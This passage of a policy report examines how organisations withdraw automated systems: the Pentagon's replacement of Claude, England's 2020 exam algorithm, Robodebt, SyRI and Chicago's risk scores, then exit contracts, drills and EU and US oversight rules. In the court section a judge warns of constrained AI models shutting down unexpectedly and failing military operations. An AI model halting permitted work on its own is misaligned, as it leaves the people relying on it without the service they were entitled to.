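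Hidden components complicated the contractors' part of the order. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. They might be unable to confirm, for instance, that none of their open-source code came from the company. Turner expected many units to ask for exemptions.

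Some smaller suppliers began switching within days. An investor at J2 Ventures said ten of the firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up has fewer dependencies to trace than the Pentagon, and a defence contract may provide most of its income.

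### Excel and unfinished workflows

Early estimates of how long the change would take varied widely, partly because they covered different tasks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The news site Defense One estimated that finding and deploying another platform would take three months or longer, as cited in TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*.

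The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, who told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Changing only the model inside an existing system is probably a smaller job.

The largest technical problem was Maven, a platform that the data company Palantir runs for the department. Analysts use it to organise intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed this material, for example to identify possible targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software.

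Claude was thus both a component of Maven and a tool for building it. If Claude were removed, software that depends on it as a component would stop working, while software written with it could keep running but might be harder for engineers to repair or extend.

A Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were now doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large data sets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful. Reuters gave no figures for how much slower the work became or how many people did it, so its report shows only that staff could still do some of these tasks within weeks of the order.

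Reluctance also slowed the removal. Military Times reports that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Developers did not want to lose agents they had built to search data. Such delays make it hard to tell how much of the time the department took was technically necessary.

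### Was Claude gone by October?

On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said everything on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say what the 90% measured, and the remaining 10% could include the dependencies that are hardest to replace.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The department made its statement only after the BBC asked about this use.

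Several sources also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions to other models while some users or connected programs still had Claude, or the sources may have been describing an arrangement that had recently ended. Michael had an interest in making the change look quick and easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so neither account is clearly more reliable. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

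Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, supported the department's claim that the change was complete. He said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and that operations were unaffected (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Palantir sells the platform, so it has good reason to say that customers can change models without trouble.

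Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC in November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and ruled out supply-chain work too, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out minor uses elsewhere in the department, though he may have been speaking loosely.

If the statement of 5 October was accurate, the removal took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement. The department missed his deadline by 39 days and the memo's by 33.

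### The court cases

The courts have given conflicting rulings on whether the order was lawful, because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

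On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, as MeriTalk explains. The majority found no retaliation and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

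On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The company also said the court had let the Pentagon skip the procedure that should come before a designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

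Katsas's concern about sudden shutdowns is about dependence. Any model for which the military has no fallback can fail at a bad moment, whether or not its supplier restricts its use. A second model from a different supplier would protect the military in either case, if engineers had already tested it in the same workflows.

Even a ruling for Anthropic might not bring Claude back. Michael said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Engineers have also rebuilt workflows around other models, so the difficulty of switching, which once helped keep Claude in place, now helps keep its replacements there.

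### A change of supplier

The Pentagon planned to replace Claude from the start. Two weeks before Hegseth's announcement, the official who spoke to Axios said that cutting ties would require "an orderly replacement". Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Sankar in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The Pentagon's costs were mostly for changing programs, which the firm in the earlier example could do for £5m, whereas returning the work to people would have cost that firm £30m.

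The change counts against the claim that organisations cannot remove AI systems they depend on. The department removed a model that it used in military operations, during a war and against the wishes of some of its staff, and finished about five weeks late. Those staff may have lost time and capability. Michael, though, said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but in March a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers. These opinions come from people on different sides of the argument, and the models had changed between the two statements.

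The Pentagon also had advantages that most organisations lack: an order from the president, a large budget and several suppliers eager to take Anthropic's place. Claude had been in use there for only a year or two, whereas British post offices have relied on Horizon since 1999. And because Palantir kept Maven running, analysts could keep using a familiar platform while the models behind it changed.

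The effort needed to return Maven's work to people is much less certain. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Fifty people working for 14 days is 700 days of work, so the military would need 700 trained planners working without a day off to plan 1,000 strikes every day by hand. This figure depends on a claim by the company that sells the system, and it covers only the planning. Without Maven, the military would also probably attempt fewer strikes, so part of the loss would be speed.

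Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, with "a human still in the loop". Changing the model doesn't give that person more time to check a target. Bloomberg reported that staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children. Sankar called this account inaccurate and thought human error was the likely cause, but deferred to the investigation's final report. Clubic reports that Palantir has since introduced AI agents to check one step of the targeting process.

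## Systems that were withdrawn and what made it possible

When the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, software continued to do the work. Other public bodies have taken decisions away from automated systems and returned them to people. England's exam regulator did this in 2020, four days after publishing results. The Australian government took more than three years to end Robodebt, a scheme that raised false welfare debts. A Dutch court stopped the fraud-detection system SyRI, and the Chicago police dropped a risk-scoring program as its funding ran out.

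### England's exam algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then used a statistical model to decide students' grades, including those for A levels, the exams that most 18-year-olds need for university. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based on the school's past results and on how well its 2020 students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order.

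If the model predicted two A grades for a school's 20 history students but their teachers thought five deserved an A, the students the teachers ranked third, fourth and fifth would get a B at best, however good their work was. Ofqual overruled teachers because their estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%. But the model could not make reliable predictions for very small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' estimates there, which helped private schools in particular.

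Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the model had lowered about 281,000 of the teachers' 718,276 A-level grades (39.1%) and raised 2.2%. Ofqual had expected some mistakes, especially for bright students at schools with weak past results. Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, put these at about 0.2% of grades and said Ofqual had relied on appeals to correct them. The expected mistakes could therefore explain only a small share of the lowered grades, and most of the students affected objected to losing a grade because of a ranking and a prediction, without having sat an exam.

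Ofqual changed course without an order from a court or regulator. Students protested, Scotland had already abandoned its own version on 11 August, and Ofqual gave way after "considerable pressure" (Tes, *In full*, 2020). On 17 August, Taylor announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). Ofqual did not try to build a better model. Taylor later told MPs that a better one would not have made the results much more acceptable, and that similar models had failed in all four nations of the United Kingdom.

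The teachers' grades could replace the model's at once because exam boards had held them since June, but the results were no longer comparable with those of other years. Under the model, the share of A-level grades at A or above would have been 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, but with the teachers' grades it was 12.9 points higher. Independent schools gained 17.1 points and sixth-form colleges 9.7, partly because independent schools have more students close to an A. The change also disrupted university admissions, and Taylor expected it to affect the following year's applicants, who would compete for the same places.

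### Robodebt

Robodebt determined whether Australians had received too much in benefits and how much they owed. It often used averaged yearly income, although benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The program averages her income over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the program calculates that she was overpaid A$400 a fortnight and bills her A$5,200. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but she may need payslips from several years ago to show this.

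Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019, and affected about 450,000 overall. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. The commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the attorney-general quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

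Complaints multiplied soon after the full launch in 2016. From 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals cancelled individual debts because an average income did not prove that the person owed money. Each ruling settled only the case before it, and the government did not appeal and kept using averages to claim debts from other people. In November 2019, with a test case and a class action under way, it stopped raising debts from averages alone. The Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared the debt in the test case invalid. After that, officials needed evidence of a person's actual earnings before they could claim a debt.

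TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them, since the refunds of about A$720 million, two rounds of compensation, and the latest legal and administrative costs come to only about A$1.4 billion.

### SyRI

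SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, flagged people for the Dutch authorities to consider investigating for benefit or tax fraud. It combined records from several agencies and gave points for warning signs, with more points for rarer ones. One sign was that two people claiming benefits from different addresses seemed to live together. If the total passed a threshold, analysts checked the result and could send a risk report to the agency concerned. Officials still had to establish whether there was any fraud.

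SyRI's main fault was secrecy. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) notes that the model and its warning signs were secret and that nobody had to tell people about the reports on them. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The groups that sued argued that looking for fraud only in poor areas uncovers more of it there, which then seems to confirm the areas' bad reputation. The court ruled that the law breached the right to private life because it gave nobody a way to check whether SyRI discriminated against people or accused the wrong ones. It did not find that SyRI had done either.

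A coalition of civil-rights groups began the case in March 2018, and the Netherlands' largest trade union joined it. They won in February 2020, six years after the SyRI law took effect. The court declared the SyRI provisions not binding on the successful groups and the people they represented, and dismissed their other demands. Philip Alston, a United Nations expert on poverty, said in a statement carried by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) that the court had ordered an immediate halt, which overstates the ruling. But the government did not appeal, and SyRI lost its legal basis in practice.

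Agencies went back to other ways of choosing whom to investigate. They could still exchange data under a neighbouring section of the same law, because the court had left that section in force. The government had to pay the winning claimants €3,250.51 in legal costs. It also lost the chance to detect whatever fraud SyRI would have uncovered, though this was probably little, since agencies had started only five SyRI projects since 2015.

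### Chicago's risk scores

From 2012 the Chicago police used a series of models to estimate how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. Most versions were known as the Strategic Subject List. Officers used the scores to help decide whom to visit with a warning and an offer of social services, and commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

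The Chicago Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, found serious faults in both the scores and their use in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It reported that nearly 400,000 people had a score in July 2018. Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got one, even if the offence was minor or a court later acquitted them, while shooting victims with no arrests got none. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some records showed people committing crimes after their death. One commander thought about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates, although the police had confirmed only 16.3% as members.

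Outside evaluation came too late to help. The research organisation RAND assessed the first version of the model, but when it published its findings, the police said they were already using the fifth version.

No outside body made the Chicago police stop using their predictive risk models. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group, pointed to years of public criticism and a study that found the lists ineffective, but the program ran for about seven years. The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would end it. The federal grant that paid for it expired on 30 September, and they shut it down on 1 November. Officers kept visiting people but chose them by other means, and the inspector general advised the police to check whether those methods worked any better. The models took ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants to develop, according to the Chicago Office of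 Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*.

### Four conditions compared

A system might be easier to withdraw if there is a fallback, if its harm is visible, if an outside body can order a stop, or if few other systems need its output.

| | Fallback at hand | Visible harm | Outside body could order a stop | Few others used the output |
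|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam algorithm | Yes: teachers' grades | Yes, on results day | Courts, though none had to | No: universities, colleges and employers did |
| Robodebt | Yes: claim no debt without proof | Yes, but hard to prove | Yes: a court | Mostly |
| SyRI | Yes: ordinary investigations | No | Yes: a court | Yes |
| Chicago | Yes: officers' other methods | Only partly | Not the inspector general | No: other agencies saw scores |

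Only the fallback was present in all four cases, and outside England it mostly meant doing without the system. If Robodebt had sent no letters one Monday, the government would have collected less money, but no claimant would have gone unpaid. If a program that calculates benefits stops, somebody has to work out the payments that day. Horizon, which stayed in British post offices after a court had found it faulty, also did work that could not wait. The harm done when a system's work stops is therefore a better guide to how easily an organisation can withdraw it than whether people could do all of it by hand.

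The exam algorithm could not be withdrawn without a replacement, because students needed grades and universities were waiting for them. Other institutions relied on its output more than on that of the other three systems, yet it was withdrawn fastest. The teachers' grades that replaced it came in the same form, so universities' software could process them in the same way. Universities still had to find room for additional successful applicants, but nobody had to rebuild the admissions system.

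Systems seem to have been withdrawn faster when their harm was easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of students received disappointing grades on the same morning and could compare their experiences. Robodebt's victims got their letters one at a time, and each letter made the debt look like the recipient's own mistake. People with a SyRI risk report usually could not complain about it because they did not know it existed. The civil-rights groups got round this by challenging the law itself, which did not require finding someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

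The power to stop a system also did not guarantee its withdrawal. Courts could have ended Robodebt in 2016, but only if somebody brought a suitable case, and in the meantime the government could settle or ignore individual disputes. Other watchdogs lacked the power. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, said during the exam dispute that regulating the operational use of such models was outside its role.

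Chicago shows that a system can be withdrawn without most of the conditions in place. The harm was hard to see, the inspector general could only make recommendations, and the county sheriff was using the scores in his own programs. The police still withdrew the system, most likely because they had made no arrangements to keep it. As late as January 2019, they had no plan for running it after the grant ended. When they decided to end it in August, they still did not have a copy of the algorithm from the university team that had built it.

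Dependence on a supplier usually helps keep a system in place, but here it helped end one. The police could do without the scores, so losing the people who produced them was not an emergency. Criticism may also have made the police less willing to seek new funding, but the record doesn't show how much each reason mattered. The case adds a condition missing from the table, which is whether anyone is willing to keep paying for the system.

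### Stopping a system and undoing its decisions

A government can stop a program with a single decision, but it may have to review every affected person's case to undo the program's effects. If an Australian official needed two hours to trace old payslips and recalculate one person's debt, reviewing 450,000 people's debts would take 900,000 hours, or roughly 500 officials working for a year. The government avoided much of this work by refunding or cancelling debts based on averaged income in bulk, just as the UK Parliament later quashed most of the Horizon convictions at once.

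Compensation has taken far longer, because a refund doesn't make up for the harm. The class action's first settlement led to about A$112 million in payments in 2022. The royal commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme, and the claimants' lawyers successfully appealed for more compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

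About 125,000 people registered for the new money, an average of A$3,800 each. They can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The law firm in charge expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but to start paying those who choose an assessment only in mid-2028. The money cannot undo the suicides, and some recipients will have waited more than eight years for it since the government stopped using averages.

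England could correct its grades within days because the teachers' original grades were already on file. For every entry, exam boards compared the teachers' grade with the model's and kept the higher, which was the model's in 15,939 A-level entries. Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) records that students received results under the new rule for GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds, on 20 August. But a corrected grade did not automatically restore a university place that had gone to someone else. Keeping people's original judgements alongside a program's output makes the decision much easier to reverse, but some of what others have since done because of it may remain hard to undo.

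Ending SyRI did not oblige the government to destroy the data it had collected. The claimants asked the court to order this, but it refused because their demand was too general and depended on individual circumstances. It also refused to make the government release the risk models. The SyRI law required data to be removed within two years, so many of the records should have been deleted anyway. But people who were investigated because of a risk report would not learn this from the deletion alone, and deleting the records can make it harder for them to find out.

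In Chicago the scores had spread beyond the program that produced them. From March 2015 officers mentioned them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and the police sometimes sent prosecutors records that included a defendant's score. Senior police staff wrongly told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The advisory therefore recommended deleting scores from police databases, cutting off outside access and telling commanders that the program was over. Even after a thorough clean-up, the police could not identify every decision a score had influenced, because nobody had monitored how people used the scores.

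### Similar tools under other names

SyRI succeeded earlier systems. In 2005, Dutch agencies began comparing water-use figures with benefit records in 65 municipalities to find people who had given false information about their living arrangements. The data protection authority criticised the project, and investigators moved the matching to a separate environment called the "black box", which closed in 2010. Agencies kept using similar techniques, and SyRI got its own law in 2014.

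Similar practices seem to have continued after the 2020 ruling against SyRI. In 2022 the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports reported that Dutch authorities were still using an adapted version of the system in some poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data sharing between public bodies that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The nickname exaggerates the likeness, since the law mainly concerns organised and financial crime. But the court had not banned risk scoring. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data but objected to the lack of safeguards, so the government could try again with better ones.

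In January 2019, the Chicago police replaced the Strategic Subject List with a sixth version under a new name, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which sorted people into tiers and no longer counted drug arrests or gang membership. Some police orders still referred to the old list seven months later. The department later ended the program, but it told the inspector general that it might develop other predictive programs.

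Australia still uses software to check claimants' incomes. Employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, and the welfare agency uses those figures to help fill in claimants' income reports. This has the same purpose as Robodebt, but the agency no longer has to guess fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, which was Robodebt's central fault.

When the government cancelled exams in England again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The regulator worried that such a reaction would discourage public bodies from using models that could help them. Exams returned in 2022. Examiners use statistics to help set grade boundaries, as they did before the pandemic, but students are again graded on their own exam papers.

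### Withdrawals that nobody hears about

All four systems attracted attention because they failed in public. An agency that drops a program at the end of a contract rarely makes the news, and neither does one that wants to drop a program but can't. The known cases therefore cannot show how often withdrawal succeeds.

News coverage alone can't show how often attempts to withdraw a system succeed. Suppose newspapers cover 20 attempts, of which 15 succeed, a rate of 75%. If another 200 agencies also tried without publicity and 180 succeeded, the overall rate would be 89%. If only 20 of those 200 succeeded, it would be 16%. Alston called the SyRI ruling one of the first in which a court anywhere had stopped a digital welfare system on human-rights grounds. That suggests such rulings were rare in 2020, but it doesn't show how many people had sought one.

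The same problem weakens the comparison of conditions. Every withdrawn system in the table had a fallback, but many systems still running may have one too, in which case having a fallback would explain little about why systems were withdrawn. Finding out would require a list of all the systems in use in a given year, including successful ones that drew little attention, and a record of what had happened to each ten years later.

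These four systems were also much less entrenched than the benefits program an agency has relied on for fifteen years. The exam algorithm's A-level grades stood for four days, and SyRI produced only a handful of projects. Robodebt was larger, but the government could manage without the money it collected. None of the four bodies had to find thousands of trained people to take over essential work immediately, so their experience is weak evidence of how withdrawal would go for an organisation that did.

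## Rules and designs that keep withdrawal possible

England's exam boards could return to teachers' grades within days because they had already collected those grades. An organisation that relies on a system for essential daily work needs a similar fallback, and has to pay for it while the system is working well and the expense looks pointless. Most measures remove only one obstacle, so an agency with an excellent contract but no trained clerks still can't resume making decisions itself.

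### Fallbacks and drills

A maintained fallback lets people do the work from the first morning the system is off. For a benefits agency, the fallback is a set of forms, a list of staff who can leave other jobs, and a written version of the rules the system applies. These take little work to prepare but more to test, because the agency has to hold a drill in which one office switches the system off and staff decide the day's cases without it.

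Other departments can run for a while on stored awards, so the drill must last longer than the awards do or start with them already out of date.

Most of the evidence on fallbacks comes from emergencies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computers, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. They kept treating emergencies, but they worked well below their normal capacity and cancelled many outpatient appointments. The health service needed about four months to restore its systems.

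Finance is one of the few sectors where the law requires regular tests. The European Union's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024) requires financial firms to assess whether their plans would keep critical functions running. A bank can often pass by switching to a second data centre that runs the same software, so passing doesn't show that its employees could do the work without the software.

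### Required manual practice

Practice helps people keep skills they may lose when automation does the work, and aviation has the most developed rules for it. Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration has required airline pilots to train in hand-flying a simulator at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. Its November 2022 guidance, which airlines don't have to follow, also recommends that they adopt a policy on hand-flying during ordinary flights, so that pilots know when it is appropriate and get chances to do it.

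Hand-flying practice may not be enough, since the 16 pilots in the simulator study had more trouble keeping track of the flight than controlling the aircraft. They would probably have gained more from practising navigation without the flight management computer and diagnosing unfamiliar faults. For a benefits clerk, the equivalent is practising how to work out which rule applies to an unusual household, since the sums need only a calculator.

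Practice takes simulator time and adds to the crew's workload on real flights. It is hard to measure how much skill the American requirement preserves, because it applies to every US airline and leaves no comparison group of pilots.

An organisation can also bring back training it has dropped. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after a gap of more than a decade, partly in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation.

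### Running people and system in parallel

In parallel running, people decide some real cases even though the program could decide them all. Suppose a benefits agency receives 2,000 cases each working day. A clerk needs 24 minutes to decide one from scratch, including the payment and the letter, so can decide 20 in an eight-hour day. Deciding every case by hand would take 100 clerks.

The agency instead picks 100 cases a day at random and gives them to clerks who can't see the program's answer. This work fills five full-time jobs and, at $60 an hour, costs $600,000 a year. Dividing it among 50 employees, who each do half a day a week, keeps all of them in practice for the same money.

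The comparison also shows how often the clerks and the program disagree, though a second clerk has to settle each disagreement. The choice of cases must stay random, because managers under pressure will be tempted to send the clerks only simple ones. The clerks would then lose their skill at the hard ones.

England's exams are the best evidence that an automated system can be withdrawn faster when a parallel set of human judgements exists. But they are only one case, and nobody had planned the teachers' grades as a fallback.

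### Permission that expires

A system in service normally keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. Under a time-limited authorisation, the system stops unless somebody renews the authorisation. This addresses inertia, but it adds paperwork and some uncertainty for suppliers, who may charge more for a contract that could end soon.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face will in most cases have to request permission from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the data.

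Longer periods before expiry have had mixed results. Chicago's risk scores, which the police could do without, ended soon after their grant expired. The Post Office, however, kept extending its contract for Horizon, which branches needed to trade. An expiry date doesn't reduce the cost of leaving, so a firm that would have to pay £30m to leave will keep renewing. For systems like Horizon, an expiry date would be more useful if renewal required a recent successful drill.

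### Contracts with exit terms

Exit terms address dependence on a supplier. The most demanding rules are in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For a technology service that supports a critical or important function, it works at three points:

1. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.
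2. While the contract runs, the firm must have an exit strategy and a documented, "sufficiently tested" plan for leaving without disrupting its business, breaking regulations or harming customers.
3. When the firm leaves, the supplier must keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

The contract must also let the firm leave if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract's terms, shows weaknesses in data security, or makes it impossible for regulators to supervise the firm properly. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, which provides part of the dependency map it would need before switching anything off.

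DORA's terms would have helped the Pentagon when it decided to remove Claude, but DORA deals almost entirely with replacing one system with another. Bringing a service "in-house" normally means that the bank runs the software itself, so a bank could comply in full without employing anyone able to assess a loan by hand.

A contract can also help people take over from an automated system. DORA requires suppliers to return a firm's data in an easily accessible format when a contract ends. Clerks taking over the work need that data as much as a new supplier does. An agency could add to its contract a right to a readable copy of the program's rules.

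### The right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision completely if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person;
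- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A welfare agency will usually rely on a law, so claimants' protection depends on the safeguards in that law.

Regulators and courts have partly closed the loophole that Green saw in the word "solely". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test as whether a person was meaningfully involved, and links Article 22 to a fine of €825 million on Uber. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. Looking in effect at who had the real authority, it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

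However, Article 22 protects individuals, and it preserves only a small human capacity to decide cases. If one claimant in a hundred asked for a human decision, the agency with 2,000 cases a day would have 20 to reconsider, which one clerk could handle. It would need 100 clerks to decide all its cases without the program.

The article may also become weaker. The European Commission has proposed treating an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that automation could then become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". The Commission has a reasonable point, because a person could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a very strict reading the exception for contracts would almost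 never apply. But if her reading is right, a company could rebuild its service around a program, as in Weizenbaum's account of entrenchment, and then justify the program legally by pointing to that dependence.

The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but they still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament.

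### A stop button with nobody behind it

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. The rule requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice faults and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

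Stopping a factory robot usually leaves it in a safe state, but stopping a benefits program is safe only if somebody else can do its work, because people otherwise go without money. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend the system if the agency has reason to think that using it presents a risk. Neither article requires the agency to keep enough staff to decide cases during the suspension, and an agency without those staff has a strong motive not to find a risk.

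Users must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which makes it easier to trace and undo wrong decisions. That minimum would have been too short for the victims of Robodebt and Horizon, who needed records from years earlier.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

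Systems already in use on those dates get more lenient treatment. *Article 111*, as amended, brings them under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules indefinitely by making no significant changes to its design. This spares firms the cost of reworking old systems, but also gives them a new reason to keep those systems.

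### The American deadline

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, required agencies to "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that did not comply with minimum practices. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had 365 days to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route of appeal.

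This OMB rule predates 2025. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reports that a Biden administration memo set a deadline of 1 December 2024 and allowed requests for an extension. When one commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI, OMB (2024) cited its powers under the AI in Government Act. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and universities. The order to stop has survived a change of administration, although a later one could rescind it.

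The instruction has four large gaps:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify the waiver again each year. But the more an agency depends on a system, the stronger its case for a waiver becomes, as with the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude.
- **Simple programs.** OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have escaped, and so would Horizon. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion.
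- **Enforcement.** The instruction creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.
- **The work itself.** Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a failing system, but they need a fail-safe only "when practicable", and OMB does not tell them to keep people who could take over.

OMB also advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in, but this advice is much weaker than DORA's requirement. A companion memo goes a little further and requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

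### What agencies stopped

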